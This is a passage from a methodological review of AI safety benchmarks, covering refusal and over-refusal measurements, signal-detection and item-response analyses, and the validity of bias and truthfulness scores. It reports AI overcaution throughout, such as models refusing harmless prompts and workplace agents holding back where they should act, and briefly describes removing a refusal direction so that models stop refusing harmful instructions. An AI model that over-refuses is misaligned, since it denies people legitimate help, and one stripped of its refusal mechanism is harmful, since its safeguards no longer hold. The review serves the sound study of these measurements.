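| Llama 2 70B, no system prompt | 97.5% | 14% | 3.0 | −0.4 |
| GPT-4 | 97.5% | 6.4% | 3.5 | −0.2 |
| Mistral 7B, safety system prompt | 87.5% | 9.6% | 2.5 | 0.1 |
| Mistral 7B, no system prompt | 23.5% | 0.8% | 1.7 | 1.6 |

Llama 2 with its original system prompt is a real example of Model B. It scored two points higher than GPT-4 on the unsafe prompts but refused six times as many safe ones. It fully refused 24 of the 25 questions that used violent words in a harmless setting such as a video game. Röttger and colleagues think such models react to individual words like "kill" and ignore the rest of the sentence.

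Removing Llama 2's system prompt greatly changed its strictness but barely changed how well it distinguished safe from unsafe prompts (d′), while Mistral's safety prompt changed both. These values are imprecise when a model refuses nearly all unsafe prompts. For example, if Llama 2 had failed to refuse one more of the 200 unsafe prompts, its d′ would have fallen from 2.9 to 2.6.

XSTest soon became too easy. Cui, Chiang and colleagues (2024) report in *OR-Bench* that Llama 3 70B answered nearly all of XSTest's 250 safe prompts. They used a language model to rewrite harmful prompts as harmless ones and kept the 80,000 that a panel of three other models judged safe. From these they picked about 1,000 that several leading models had refused, and added 600 toxic prompts as a check.

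Across 32 models, the rank correlation between refusing the toxic prompts and refusing the hard harmless ones was 0.89. Claude 3 Opus refused 91% of the harmless prompts and GPT-4o only 6.7%. The two refusal rates also often rose or fell together across successive releases of one model. The first version of GPT-3.5 Turbo in the study refused 57% of the harmless prompts. The last refused 13%, but also only 62% of the toxic ones.

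When Cui and colleagues also gave that last version a system prompt telling it to be helpful and safe, it refused about 35% more toxic prompts and about 55% more harmless ones. If these are percentage points, d′ stayed at about 1.4 while c fell from 0.4 to −1.2.

The 0.89 correlation is probably too high for ordinary requests. The team chose the hard prompts because models had refused them, and they acknowledge that this amplifies the differences between models. Some of these prompts may also be harmful. The team estimates that up to 1.8% of the 80,000 prompts that pass the panel are toxic. That would be up to about 1,400 prompts, more than the hard subset contains. Models refuse toxic prompts more often, so choosing refused prompts would tend to select toxic ones. Some correct refusals would then count as over-refusals and push the correlation up.

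### Newer evidence on over-refusal

A later study, *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026), sorted the replies of 21 open-weight models into refusals, safe answers and unsafe answers. Over-refusal and harmful compliance (unsafe answers to toxic prompts) were almost uncorrelated, at −0.032. Al Hasan and Biswas conclude that safety has two separate dimensions.

This result depends heavily on one model. Airavata, a 7B model from India, refused 41% of the harmless OR-Bench prompts and still gave unsafe answers to 12% of the toxic ones. Without it, the published OR-Bench rates give a correlation of −0.38. The rank correlation is −0.32 with Airavata included. Both values are negative, so models that refuse more harmless prompts tend to give fewer unsafe answers. This trade-off has the same direction as in OR-Bench but is much weaker. With so few models, the 95% interval around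 −0.32 includes zero.

Several differences in design could explain why it is weaker:

- The harmless prompts were easier. Llama 3 8B refused 11% of them, compared with 69% of the hard subset in the study by Cui and colleagues.
- An answer counts as harmful compliance only if its content is unsafe. A model can do well by giving a harmless answer to a toxic prompt, without refusing.
- Ten of the models gave unsafe answers to fewer than 1% of the toxic prompts, which leaves little variation to correlate with anything.
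- The sample has no proprietary models, and in OR-Bench the older Claude models were among the strictest.

Al Hasan and Biswas also found that their two judges agreed only weakly on harmful compliance (0.356), which would pull any correlation towards zero.

Over-refusal may not be a single trait either, since tests of it often disagree. *aiXamine* (2025), an evaluation platform, reports scores on four over-refusal tests. Among five models it compares, Gemini 2.0 Flash does worst on OR-Bench, scoring 65 out of 100, but gets 89 on XSTest. DeepSeek Chat gets 94 on OR-Bench and does worst on XSTest, with 68. Across the five models, the rank correlation between the two tests is −0.30, though five models are too few to show more than that the choice of test can matter.

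*Understanding and Mitigating Overrefusal in LLMs* (2025) shows that refusal rates depend heavily on which prompts researchers select. Its prompts lie close to the boundary between what models refuse and what they answer, and models refused them much more often than prompts from the broader OR-Bench pool. The increase was sharp for Llama 2 but small for DeepSeek-R1.

General ability does not seem to explain over-refusal well. *FalseReject* (2025) found no consistent relation between over-refusal and size among Llama 3 models from 1 to 405 billion parameters, and GPT-4.5 and o1 answered fewer harmless prompts than the small Llama 3.2 1B. A tendency to refuse is therefore a plausible second source of shared variance, alongside capability.

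Frontier models of 2026 still over-refuse in some fields. *RefusalBench* (2026) covers biology questions at several levels of risk, and three models refused more than half of the legitimate research requests. GPT-5.5 refused 57.9% of these but only 51.9% of the borderline ones, a d′ of −0.15 between the two levels, so its refusals did not track the risk. *SteerBench-Work* (2026) tests workplace agents, and its models held back in 28.1% of the cases where they should have gone ahead but went ahead in only 1.0% of the cases where they should have held back. Nearly all of these models would be rated excellent on a benchmark made only of cases where the model should hold back.

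### The refusal axis

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found a refusal factor across 134 models. HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, which correlate at 0.89, are at one end, and OR-Bench-Hard, which correlates with them at −0.67 to −0.77, is at the other.

Their one-factor item model has the same opposition, with loadings of +0.92 and +0.90 against −0.64. All three would load positively on a general factor of safety, because each rewards what its designers consider good behaviour.

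Signal detection gives a rough idea of how much of this is strictness. The definitions of d′ and c imply that

z(H) = d′/2 − c and z(F) = −d′/2 − c

Suppose that d′ and c vary independently across models. The correlation between refusing harmful requests and refusing harmless ones is then

r = (Var(c) − Var(d′)/4) / (Var(c) + Var(d′)/4)

The correlation r would be 1 if models differed only in strictness and −1 if they differed only in discrimination, because a more discriminating model refuses more harmful requests and fewer harmless ones. Strictness accounts for (1 + r)/2 of the variance in z(H). Reversing the sign of the OR-Bench-Hard correlations gives an r of 0.67 to 0.77, so strictness accounts for about 83% to 89% of the variance between models on the harm benchmarks, and discrimination for the rest.

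This is only an approximation, because the harmful and harmless prompts come from different benchmarks and the correlations use IRT abilities in place of z values. Random error lowers r and is counted as discrimination, so the true share of strictness would be higher than estimated. Selecting the hard prompts probably inflates r, which would have the opposite effect.

Models also differ in discrimination, which a suite containing only harmful requests cannot measure. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (Gupta and Tanwisuth, 2026) reports d′ on HarmBench and XSTest. Among ten open-weight models that received all 850 requests, d′ ranged from 0.98 to 3.02. With a neutral threshold, the model with the lowest d′ would refuse 69% of harmful requests and 31% of harmless ones, and the model with the highest would refuse 93% and 7%. The study also gives values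 for three frontier models, from 2.88 for Claude Opus 5.5 to 4.08 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, but these are based on only 28 to 30 requests each.

The main experiment varied the system prompt and kept the requests the same. The prompts came in eight types, such as "answer when possible" or "refuse when unsafe", and three levels of detail.

| System prompt | Mean d′ | Mean c |
|---|---|---|
| Vague wording | 2.36 | 0.51 |
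| Explicit conditions | 2.35 | 0.44 |
| Explicit conditions and a fallback rule | 2.41 | 0.36 |

More detailed prompts made the models stricter without making them reliably better at telling requests apart. Prompt type had a small effect on d′ and a much larger effect on c. All 13 models were stricter under prompts that emphasised refusing than under prompts that emphasised answering.

A model's position on the refusal axis therefore depends partly on its instructions, and a company that deploys the model can change that position with a few sentences. Differences between models were still far larger than differences between prompts. Gupta and Tanwisuth counted only outright refusals, so a model that declines a harmful request and suggests something safe looks as if it failed to detect the harm. On a sample of replies from the frontier models, a human rater agreed with the automatic labels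 only 69% of the time.

A new version of a model can differ from the old one in discrimination (d′), in response bias (c), or in both. *AgentAbstain* (2026) applied the same analysis to agents that should sometimes decline to act. Between two generations of DeepSeek models, d′ hardly changed (1.27 to 1.32), while c rose from 0.49 to 0.76, which in this test means a stronger tendency to act. GPT-5.5 had a higher d′ than GPT-5.4 (1.78 against 1.37) and was also more inclined to act. It would score lower than GPT-5.4 on a benchmark that counted only correct refusals to act (about 66% against 71%), because its greater readiness to act outweighs its better discrimination.

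### Evidence from inside models

Researchers can also intervene on a model's internal workings to see what makes it refuse. As a model processes text, it represents each piece as a long list of numbers, called activations, which can be pictured as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) compared the average activations for harmful and harmless instructions in each of 13 open chat models. The difference between the two averages gave them a direction in this space. When they removed that direction from the activations, the models largely stopped refusing harmful instructions, and when they added it, the models refused harmless ones too.

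*The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (Wollschläger et al., 2025) later found several independent directions that control refusal. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao et al., 2025) found one direction for how harmful a request seems to a model and another for refusing it. Pushing a model along the refusal direction made it refuse without changing how harmful it judged the request to be. Recognising harm and being ready to refuse therefore seem to be partly separate inside a model too, which resembles the distinction between d′ and c.

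*Large Language Models Generate Harmful Content Using a Distinct, Unified Mechanism* (ICML 2026) reports experiments in which researchers removed selected weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Many kinds of harmful output depended on the same small set of weights. These weights are largely separate from the ones behind harmless abilities, and alignment training concentrates them further. A model's ability to recognise and explain harmful content does not depend on them in the same way.

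These experiments make a refusal factor plausible. If one mechanism controls refusals of requests about weapons, fraud and harassment, training that strengthens it will raise safety scores on all three topics together, and scores on benchmarks of harmful requests will correlate across models.

Studies of refusal directions do not show that the refusal mechanism causes the differences between models. Llama 2 may refuse more than Mistral because its refusal mechanism triggers more easily, or because it classifies more requests as dangerous. Researchers also compute the directions separately for each model, so there is no common scale on which to say that one model has "more" of the refusal direction than another. Nor does a strong factor across models show that each model has a single mechanism. The factor could come from developers who train against many harms at once, even if each model handled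 those harms with separate mechanisms.

A more direct test would be to shift several models along their own refusal directions by different amounts and run each version on HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and OR-Bench-Hard. If the scores moved in the same proportions as on the refusal axis, with the first two rising as the third fell, a change in strictness alone could reproduce the pattern between models. Cui and colleagues ran a behavioural version of this test with system prompts. On all four models they tried, an instruction to be safe as well as helpful raised refusals of both toxic and harmless prompts.

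### Scores that refusal does not explain

In the three-factor solution of Fonseca Rivera and colleagues, truthfulness correlates with refusal strictness at only 0.01. If strictness were the only thing safety benchmarks had in common, a separate truthfulness factor should not appear. With 134 models, the true correlation could be as large as about 0.17 in either direction from chance error alone, but that would still be weak.

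The individual benchmarks are less independent than the two factors. TruthfulQA correlates at −0.56 with the Adversarial Humanities Benchmark, which belongs to the refusal factor. If each benchmark loaded on only one of two unrelated factors, their correlation would be near zero, so at least one must also load on another factor. Do-Not-Answer, which tests whether models refuse harmful requests, also belongs to the truthfulness factor. The 0.01 correlation between the factors therefore shows that refusal strictness does not account for the whole suite, but it is weak evidence that truthfulness is unrelated to refusal.

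Some tests of harmful requests also seem to measure more than strictness. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues report that HarmBench and SORRY-Bench show a trade-off with over-refusal, while the two benchmarks behind the contextual harm factor do not. This is one of their reasons for treating the factor as distinct.

Petrova and Burden's general factor is harder to assess because their suite has no over-refusal test. Two things count against a pure refusal explanation. Refusing would not earn the top mark in scenarios such as the one about the founder with a loss-making business. Their factor also rises with general ability, while *FalseReject* found that ability does not strongly predict over-refusal. Running the same 24 models on XSTest and OR-Bench-Hard would give a better answer. If strictness explains the factor, the top-ranked models should refuse more harmless requests than the bottom-ranked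 ones.

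## Is refusing harmful requests a single trait?

The refusal axis and the signal detection analysis both treat a model's readiness to refuse harmful requests as one quantity. Stewart and colleagues tested that assumption on HELM Safety, using each model's replies to individual prompts. They chose this quantity, which they call "harmful refusal", because developers deliberately train models to refuse, so it looked like the suite's best candidate for a single trait.

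Their standard of validity comes from the psychologist Denny Borsboom. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Validity* adopts a version in which a test measures a trait only if the trait exists and differences in it cause differences in the scores. If refusing harmful requests meets this standard, one dimension should account for which models pass which prompts. Two models with the same refusal ability should also be equally likely to pass any given prompt, whichever company built them. Stewart and colleagues tested both predictions.

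### Three saturated datasets

Four of HELM Safety's five datasets contain harmful requests. On three of them (SimpleSafetyTests, AnthropicRedTeam and the harmful half of XSTest), the average pass rate across 81 models was between 0.92 and 0.94. At that rate, only five or six models fail a typical prompt, so the prompt's correlation with any other depends almost entirely on those few models. Kaiyom and colleagues warned of "potential saturation" when they launched the suite in 2024.

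HarmBench was the only dataset left to analyse. Its average pass rate is 0.67, so about 27 models fail a typical prompt. But it is becoming too easy for some developers' models. Anthropic's 11 models pass 88.9% of its prompts on average, and OpenAI's 21 pass 86.6%. Stanford AIMS Lab, which publishes the same HELM responses, labels HarmBench as saturated too.

The prompts come in three functional types, which Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) defined in *HarmBench*. After Stewart and colleagues applied their strict pass rule, 398 of the 400 remained:

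- **Standard (199 prompts).** A direct harmful request with no background.
- **Contextual (99 prompts).** A request that refers to a supplied text. In one, the model receives a voter's profile and has to write her a personal email claiming that Republicans stuffed ballot boxes.
- **Copyright (100 prompts).** A request to reproduce protected text.

Mazeika and colleagues also sorted the prompts by subject into seven harm domains: cybercrime, chemical and biological harm, copyright, misinformation, harassment, illegal activities and general harm. The 100 copyright prompts form their own group in both schemes.

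### One dimension, three or seven

The first test was parallel analysis on the pass/fail data. Several eigenvalues after the first exceeded the random cutoff, which counts against a single factor. Stewart and colleagues treat this as a screening result. The evidence is weak because prompts of very different difficulty can push extra eigenvalues above the cutoff even when one trait determines every answer.

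Item response models avoid this problem by estimating each prompt's difficulty. The team hid a random fifth of the responses, fitted each model to the rest, and repeated this on five random splits. They scored the predictions by log-loss, the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the fitted model gave to the observed outcome. A 90% prediction has a loss of 0.105 if it is right and 2.303 if it is wrong. Guessing a pass probability of 0.67 every time would give an average loss of about 0.634.

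Three of the fitted models have a single dimension. The Rasch model gives every prompt the same discrimination, while the two-parameter model estimates it separately for each prompt. The three-parameter model adds a floor, the chance that even a very lax language model passes. The confirmatory models assign each prompt in advance to a factor for its type or harm domain, while the exploratory models leave the loadings free.

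| Model | Dimensions | Fitted quantities | Held-out log-loss | BIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rasch | 1 | 479 | 0.330 | 21,066 |
| Two-parameter | 1 | 877 | 0.470 | 32,961 |
| Three-parameter | 1 | 1,275 | 0.322 | 28,001 |
| Exploratory | 2 | 1,754 | 0.287 | 30,421 |
| Exploratory | 10 | 8,770 | 0.284 | 101,843 |
| Three types, Rasch | 3 | 641 | 0.263 | 19,110 |
| Three types, two-parameter | 3 | 1,039 | 0.258 | 22,183 |
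| Seven domains, two-parameter | 7 | 1,363 | 0.255 | 25,080 |

The 0.470 for the two-parameter model makes a single dimension look weaker than it is. The Rasch model is a special case of the two-parameter model, so the best two-parameter fit must match the training data at least as well. But the published fit statistics imply a training misfit (−2 log L) of about 24,050 for the two-parameter model and 16,200 for the Rasch model. The estimation procedure probably stopped at a poor solution, or its priors restricted the estimates. The fairer figure for one dimension is 0.322, which Stewart and colleagues also use in their main comparison.

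The three-type model lowers the log loss from 0.322 by an average of 0.064, and by at least 0.060 on every split. This raises the typical probability that the model assigns to the actual outcome from 0.72 to 0.77. The team fitted each model from 20 random starting points per split, and every three-dimensional fit beat every one-dimensional fit on the same split.

One dimension still achieves about five sixths of the three-type model's improvement over a constant guess, although part of that comes from knowing how difficult each prompt is. Stanford AIMS Lab's Rasch analysis of the HELM responses also predicts well. Given one held-out pass and one held-out failure, it assigns the higher pass probability to the pass 92.4% of the time.

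The number of dimensions is unclear. Exploratory models with two to ten dimensions all have a log-loss between 0.282 and 0.287, which is worse than that of the three-type model, which has fewer parameters to fit noise with. The seven-domain model predicts slightly better than the three-type model, but the difference of 0.003 is smaller than the variation between splits, and the three-type model has the better BIC. Stewart and colleagues therefore prefer the three-type model but claim only that one dimension is not enough.

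### How distinct are the three types?

In the three-type model, abilities on standard and contextual requests correlate at 0.785, so they share about 62% of their variance. Copyright correlates with standard requests at 0.451, sharing only about 20% of variance, and with contextual requests at 0.603. In the seven-domain model, copyright correlates with the other domains at 0.34 to 0.64, while those domains often correlate with one another at 0.65 to 0.85.

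These correlations do not rule out a general tendency to refuse that affects all three types. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Validity* explains that correlated factors and a general factor with narrower ones beneath it can imply exactly the same data. If one general factor produced all three correlations, its loadings would have to satisfy

standard × contextual = 0.785, standard × copyright = 0.451, contextual × copyright = 0.603

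The loadings on a single general factor are 0.77 for standard requests, 1.02 for contextual requests and 0.59 for copyright requests. A loading above 1 is impossible, but 1.02 is close enough to 1 that estimation error could account for it. The results are therefore compatible with a general factor, which contextual requests would measure almost purely. A single HarmBench score would then roughly summarize refusal in general, but the three types of request would not be interchangeable.

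### Copyright and memorisation

Stewart and colleagues suggest that copyright separates from the rest because reproducing a protected text depends mostly on what a model memorised in training, and much less on whether it treats a request as harmful and declines. For example, a model that never memorised a song's lyrics can't reproduce them even if it doesn't refuse the request.

There is good evidence that HarmBench's original scoring measures capability as well as refusal on copyright prompts. For most prompts, an attempt at the harmful task counts as a failure, even if the result doesn't work. For copyright prompts, a classifier compares the reply with the protected text using hashes (short digital fingerprints) and records a failure only if the text appears. Mazeika and colleagues found no relation between robustness and size within model families, except on copyright prompts, where the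 largest models failed more often. They suspected that smaller models were unable to reproduce the texts. *Copyright Violations and Large Language Models* (2023) supports this explanation, as it found that verbatim memorisation seems to grow almost linearly with model size.

The explanation is less certain for HELM's data, because HELM uses two language models as judges instead of a hash comparison. A judge without the original text may not be able to tell real lyrics from invented ones, so it may penalise a model that tries to recall them and fails. *We Should Separate Memorization from Copyright* (2026) separates benchmarks that measure reproduction from those that measure refusal and other forms of compliance. HarmBench's hash comparison measures reproduction, whereas HELM's scores may mix the two. Researchers could settle the question by sorting the replies that passed into refusals and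 failed attempts at recall. If memorisation matters, many small models should pass without refusing.

Stewart and colleagues also checked whether the copyright prompts alone explained the extra dimensions. They removed all 100 of these prompts and compared a one-dimensional model with one that put standard and contextual requests on separate factors. Both models used two parameters per prompt.

| | One dimension | Two dimensions |
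|---|---|---|
| Held-out log-loss | 0.293 | 0.278 |
| Brier score | 0.0891 | 0.0851 |

The two-dimensional model outperformed the one-dimensional model on all five splits, so the separation does not depend entirely on copyright. But the average gain was only 0.015, less than a quarter of the 0.064 on the full dataset (where the one-dimensional model was the three-parameter version). Copyright therefore seems to account for most of the evidence against a single refusal score. Stewart and colleagues say that the remaining gain does not establish two distinct traits. It could come from the format, because a contextual prompt gives the model more to read, and the added material may affect the reply in ways that have little to do with how strict the model is.

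Fonseca Rivera and colleagues gave each of their 134 models a single HarmBench ability score before looking for factors. A single score loses little information if the prompts are standard and contextual requests, but more if they include copyright requests.

### Prompts that favour one developer's models

Differential item functioning (DIF) occurs when models from different groups have the same estimated ability but pass a prompt at different rates. A group can score higher overall without DIF. If one developer's models are generally stricter, they should pass more prompts, and the analysis adjusts for that by comparing models of similar ability.

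Stewart and colleagues compared OpenAI's models with Anthropic's, because only these two developers met their minimum of eight models. Their main method, the Mantel–Haenszel test, sorts models into three bands by estimated refusal ability and compares the two groups within each band. Take an invented result for one hard prompt:

| Ability band | OpenAI: pass / fail | Anthropic: pass / fail |
|---|---|---|
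| Low | 3 / 4 | 1 / 2 |
| Middle | 5 / 2 | 2 / 2 |
| High | 6 / 1 | 3 / 1 |

For each band, multiply OpenAI's passes by Anthropic's failures and divide by the number of models in the band. Add up the three results, then do the same with OpenAI's failures and Anthropic's passes. The ratio of the two sums is the common odds ratio:

(3×2/10 + 5×2/11 + 6×1/11) / (4×1/10 + 2×2/11 + 1×3/11) = 2.05 / 1.04 = 2.0

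An OpenAI model's odds of passing are thus about twice those of an equally strict Anthropic model. But if one of the Anthropic failures in the middle band had been a pass, the ratio would have been 1.3. Most prompts give even less information, because at the two developers' average pass rates only about four of the 32 models fail a prompt.

With 398 prompts, a 5% threshold for each would flag about 20 by chance. To prevent this, the team simulated 5,000 response tables from the fitted item response model with no difference between developers, and recorded the largest statistic in each table. They flagged a prompt only if its statistic exceeded the 95th percentile of these maxima. As a check, they fitted a logistic regression to each prompt, which predicts passing from ability and developer without using ability bands.

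| Prompts grouped by | Mantel–Haenszel flags | Logistic flags |
|---|---|---|
| Single HarmBench score | 13 | 17 |
| Three types | 1 | 2 |
| Seven domains | 2 | 5 |

Matching models on one overall score can create such flags even when each prompt is fair. Suppose two models both pass 80% of HarmBench, but one rarely refuses copyright requests and the other rarely refuses contextual ones. Each will look unexpectedly weak for its score on a whole group of prompts. If developers' models differ in this way, many prompts will seem to favour one developer. Matching models on their ability for each type of request removes this effect, and most of the flags did disappear after this change. Among the seven domains, only cybercrime kept flags under both methods, with two under one and four under the other.

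Stewart and colleagues warn that this does not rule out real differences between developers, because the ability estimate for each type comes from the same prompts being tested. If Anthropic had trained its models especially thoroughly on cybercrime, they would do better on every cybercrime prompt, their estimated cybercrime ability would rise, and matching on that ability would hide the difference.

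The less strict counts, which use a 5% threshold for each prompt, also suggest that some differences remain. The Mantel–Haenszel test flagged 94 prompts with the single score. With separate scores, it still flagged 27 of the 199 standard prompts and 16 of the 99 contextual ones, compared with about 10 and 5 expected by chance. It flagged 7 of the 100 copyright prompts, close to the expected 5.

The number of flags under the single score may also be too high, because the simulation generates each model's answers independently, although models from one developer tend to give similar answers. Imprecise matching would have added more flags if the single ability estimate came from the poorly fitting two-parameter model.

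Closed and open-weight models have very different average scores (0.776 and 0.507), but the team found no flags between them under the strict cutoff, whether it used the single score or the separate ones.

### Limits of the audit

HELM's two judges, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B, are among the 81 models, so each grades its own replies and those of its developer's other models. If a judge favours its developer's style on some prompts, that could show up as differential item functioning (DIF). Stewart and colleagues did not repeat the analysis with HarmBench's original classifiers, and doing so might give a different set of dimensions.

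A reply passes only if both judges give it the top mark, so a reply that one judge marked down slightly counts the same as full compliance with the request. An item response model for graded scores would keep the distinction, but it would require estimating several thresholds for each prompt from the same 81 models.

The sample is also less varied than its size suggests, because five of its models appear twice in different configurations, such as Claude Opus 4 with and without extended thinking. The newest models are from late 2025, and the audit covers one benchmark in one release of HELM Safety.

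The audit may be compatible with *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, which found a single dimension in MultiJail, a set of harmful requests in several languages. MultiJail's prompts are closer to HarmBench's standard requests than to its copyright prompts, and the second dimension that Stewart and colleagues found after excluding the copyright prompts improved prediction only slightly. A factor analysis that only counts dimensions that stand out from noise could easily miss an effect that small. Refusal of direct harmful requests could therefore be close to a single trait, even though HarmBench as a whole measures more than one.

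## Do truthfulness, bias, toxicity and privacy hold up as separate traits?

Suites usually report truthfulness, bias, toxicity and privacy alongside refusal. Researchers have checked whether scores agree more closely between tests that share one of these labels than between tests with different labels. They have also trained models and looked at which scores changed together.

### Eleven labels and 48 benchmarks

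Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, applied Campbell and Fiske's two conditions to 56 benchmarks. They gave each benchmark one of eleven labels, four for capabilities (reasoning, knowledge, comprehension and summarisation) and seven for safety. They used HELM's category where one existed and otherwise grouped benchmarks by the purpose described in their original papers.

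They then ran 53 instruction-tuned models from 31 families, ranging from 0.5 to 685 billion parameters. They dropped four benchmarks as saturated, because the best model led the median model by less than 5% of the score range. They dropped four more because the order of the models depended on who kept to the required answer format. Of the remaining 48, 31 have a safety label:

| Safety label | Scores kept | Examples |
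|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 10 | HarmBench, SORRY-Bench, XSTest's unsafe prompts |
| Bias | 8 | BBQ, DecodingTrust's fairness test |
| Over-refusal | 3 | OR-Bench, XSTest's safe prompts |
| Safety detection | 3 | Classifying comments as toxic or content as unsafe |
| Unsafe behaviour | 3 | WMDP, sycophancy |
| Ethics | 2 | ETHICS, MoralChoice |
| Privacy | 2 | ConfAIde, PersonalInfoLeak |

The main analysis computed a rank correlation for every pair of benchmarks and compared the averages within and between labels. The average correlation was 0.29 higher for benchmarks that shared a capability label than for those that shared a safety label. Within refusal, safety detection and bias, many pairs had correlations near or below zero. Apart from summarisation, benchmarks with different capability labels agreed as well as those with the same label, so "reasoning" and "knowledge" are hardly distinguishable.

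A second analysis fits two one-parameter IRT models to the individual answers for each pair of benchmarks. One gives every language model a single ability for both benchmarks, and the other gives it a separate ability for each. The analysis compares how well the two versions predict held-out answers using the AUC, which is the probability that the fitted model assigns a higher chance of passing to a randomly chosen pass than to a randomly chosen failure. If separate abilities raise the AUC by almost nothing, the second ability is unnecessary.

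| Pair of benchmarks | Gain in AUC from separate abilities |
|---|---|
| Both knowledge | 0.002 |
| Both over-refusal | 0.010 |
| Same capability label | 0.012 |
| Both refusal | 0.021 |
| Same safety label | 0.032 |
| One refusal, one over-refusal | 0.062 |

The gains are small in absolute terms, but their order matches the correlations. The published intervals are narrow (0.0319 to 0.0326 for the same safety label) because they come from resampling the items. They don't reflect the uncertainty that comes from the choice of language models.

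The largest gain may not show that refusal and over-refusal are separate traits. Their scores correlate at −0.42 on average, and an IRT model with one shared ability and equal discriminations cannot represent an inverse relationship. Two abilities would therefore fit better even if refusal and over-refusal were opposite ends of a single axis, as they appeared to be in the data of Fonseca Rivera and colleagues.

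Of the safety labels, over-refusal has the tests that agree most with one another. Desai and colleagues found that OR-Bench's average correlation with the other over-refusal tests, ignoring signs, was 0.52 to 0.62 higher than its average correlation with each of three capability labels. Since these averages can't be negative, the over-refusal average must be at least 0.62. This is better evidence than the disagreement between OR-Bench and XSTest among five models on *aiXamine*. However, one of the over-refusal tests, SGXSTest, is a Singaporean counterpart of XSTest and may agree with it partly for that reason.

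Ethics looks more like a capability. When the team fitted separate abilities for an ethics benchmark and a capability benchmark, the AUC improved by 0.012, the same as for two capability benchmarks. "Unsafe behaviour" also correlates with capability, but negatively, and the category combines very different things. One of its tests is WMDP, where not knowing weapons-related science counts as safe. The team scored refusals as wrong answers, so a model that refuses a question gets the same credit as one that doesn't know the answer. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 666 of the 1,000 questions.

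Ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour together had an average correlation with capability benchmarks only 0.04 higher than with other safety labels, again ignoring signs. That is weak evidence that these labels measure capability in general. The comparison also does not remove general ability from the scores, which Desai and colleagues list as a limitation, so two unrelated labels could correlate through the effect of model size that Kearns describes.

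The findings do not seem to depend on older models. Capability labels were more coherent than safety labels by 0.21 among the 27 models released before October 2024, and by 0.38 among the 26 later ones. Desai and colleagues do not conclude that the safety benchmarks are badly made, since a label may cover several properties that have no reason to correlate. They compare this to the Apgar score for newborns, which adds up five separate signs of health.

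### Eight ways to score bias

Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues (2021), Cao and colleagues (2022) and Delobelle and colleagues (2022) had already found that bias metrics for earlier language models agreed poorly. The eight bias scores that survived the screening in the 2026 study suggest why the problem has lasted:

| Score | What earns a good result |
|---|---|
| BBQ accuracy | The correct option, which is often that the question has no answer |
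| BBQ bias score | Answers that do not lean towards a stereotype |
| CALM | Similar results when a question names different groups |
| DecodingTrust fairness | Similar predictions of high income across groups |
| DiscrimEval | Similar decisions about people of different gender or race |
| GenMO | The same moral judgement of a man and a woman in matching stories |
| Difference awareness | Treating groups differently where the context calls for it |
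| Contextual awareness | Treating groups differently only where the context calls for it |

Most of these scores reward equal treatment, but difference awareness rewards unequal treatment where it is appropriate. A model that ignored group membership altogether would therefore do well on most of the scores and badly on difference awareness. The published system prompt for the two awareness tests also contains an instruction not to take any protected characteristic into account, which works directly against what difference awareness is supposed to reward.

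Several benchmarks report separate scores for gender and race, so Desai and colleagues built a small version of Campbell and Fiske's table, with gender bias and racial bias as the traits and the benchmarks as the methods. Scores from the same benchmark for different groups correlated more strongly than scores from different benchmarks for the same group, with a gap of 0.72. If gender bias were a trait, the reverse should hold. For example, BBQ's gender score should agree better with DecodingTrust's gender score than with BBQ's race score.

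Because no correlation exceeds 1, this gap means that the average correlation between different benchmarks for the same group is at most 0.28. In the newer half of the sample the gap was 0.78, so the limit is 0.22. Unrelated rankings of 26 models typically have a correlation of about 0.2, positive or negative, so the benchmarks may not agree at all on which recent models are biased against women or a particular race.

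Another problem with BBQ accuracy is that it tracks reasoning, as Burnell and colleagues and Ai2 also found. Desai and colleagues took its average correlation with the reasoning benchmarks, ignoring signs, and subtracted its average correlation with the other bias scores. The difference was 0.15, with an interval from 0.07 to 0.23 when they resampled model families.

Their explanation uses a question that describes Maria and John as often going to the gym together and asks which of them is strong. The right answer is that this can't be determined from the passage. A biased model may pick John, but so may a model that reasons badly. This explanation is plausible, but the question belongs to BBQ's ambiguous half, on which the more capable models in *Safetywashing* did slightly worse. Most of the link with reasoning probably comes from the other half, where the passage contains the answer. *Safetywashing*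 reports a correlation of 0.77 with capability on that half.

A developer could raise a model's BBQ accuracy by improving its reasoning, without changing how it treats different groups. This matters because BBQ was the only bias benchmark reported at the releases of GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and one of two for Claude Opus 4.6.

DecodingTrust's fairness score correlates more strongly with the knowledge benchmarks than with the other bias scores, by 0.14. The correlation with knowledge is negative, so more knowledgeable models tend to score worse on fairness. The test gives a model a person's race, gender, age and education, among other attributes, and asks whether the person earns more than $50,000 a year. Desai and colleagues suggest that models with more knowledge of real inequalities reproduce them in their predictions. This pattern would also fit a simpler explanation for the original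 DecodingTrust results, that weak models give everyone the same answer.

### What the truthfulness factor contains

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found a truthfulness factor based on two benchmarks, TruthfulQA and Do-Not-Answer, although Do-Not-Answer tests refusal. Ability scores on the two correlate at 0.52 across 134 models.

A factor measured by only two benchmarks is hard to interpret, because their correlation determines the product of the two loadings but not the loadings themselves. A correlation of 0.52 could come from loadings of 0.72 and 0.72, or from 0.95 and 0.55. In the second case, the factor could be nearly identical to TruthfulQA and only loosely related to Do-Not-Answer, or the reverse. The other six benchmarks narrow the possibilities somewhat, but a second test of truthfulness would narrow them much more.

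The factor also has trouble meeting the discriminant condition. TruthfulQA correlates about as strongly with the Adversarial Humanities Benchmark (−0.56) as with its partner, Do-Not-Answer, but in the opposite direction. Models that score well on TruthfulQA tend to be worse at resisting stylised harmful requests. With 134 independent models, the 95% intervals for the absolute correlations would be 0.38 to 0.63 for Do-Not-Answer and 0.43 to 0.67 for the Adversarial Humanities Benchmark, so the data can't show which relation is stronger.

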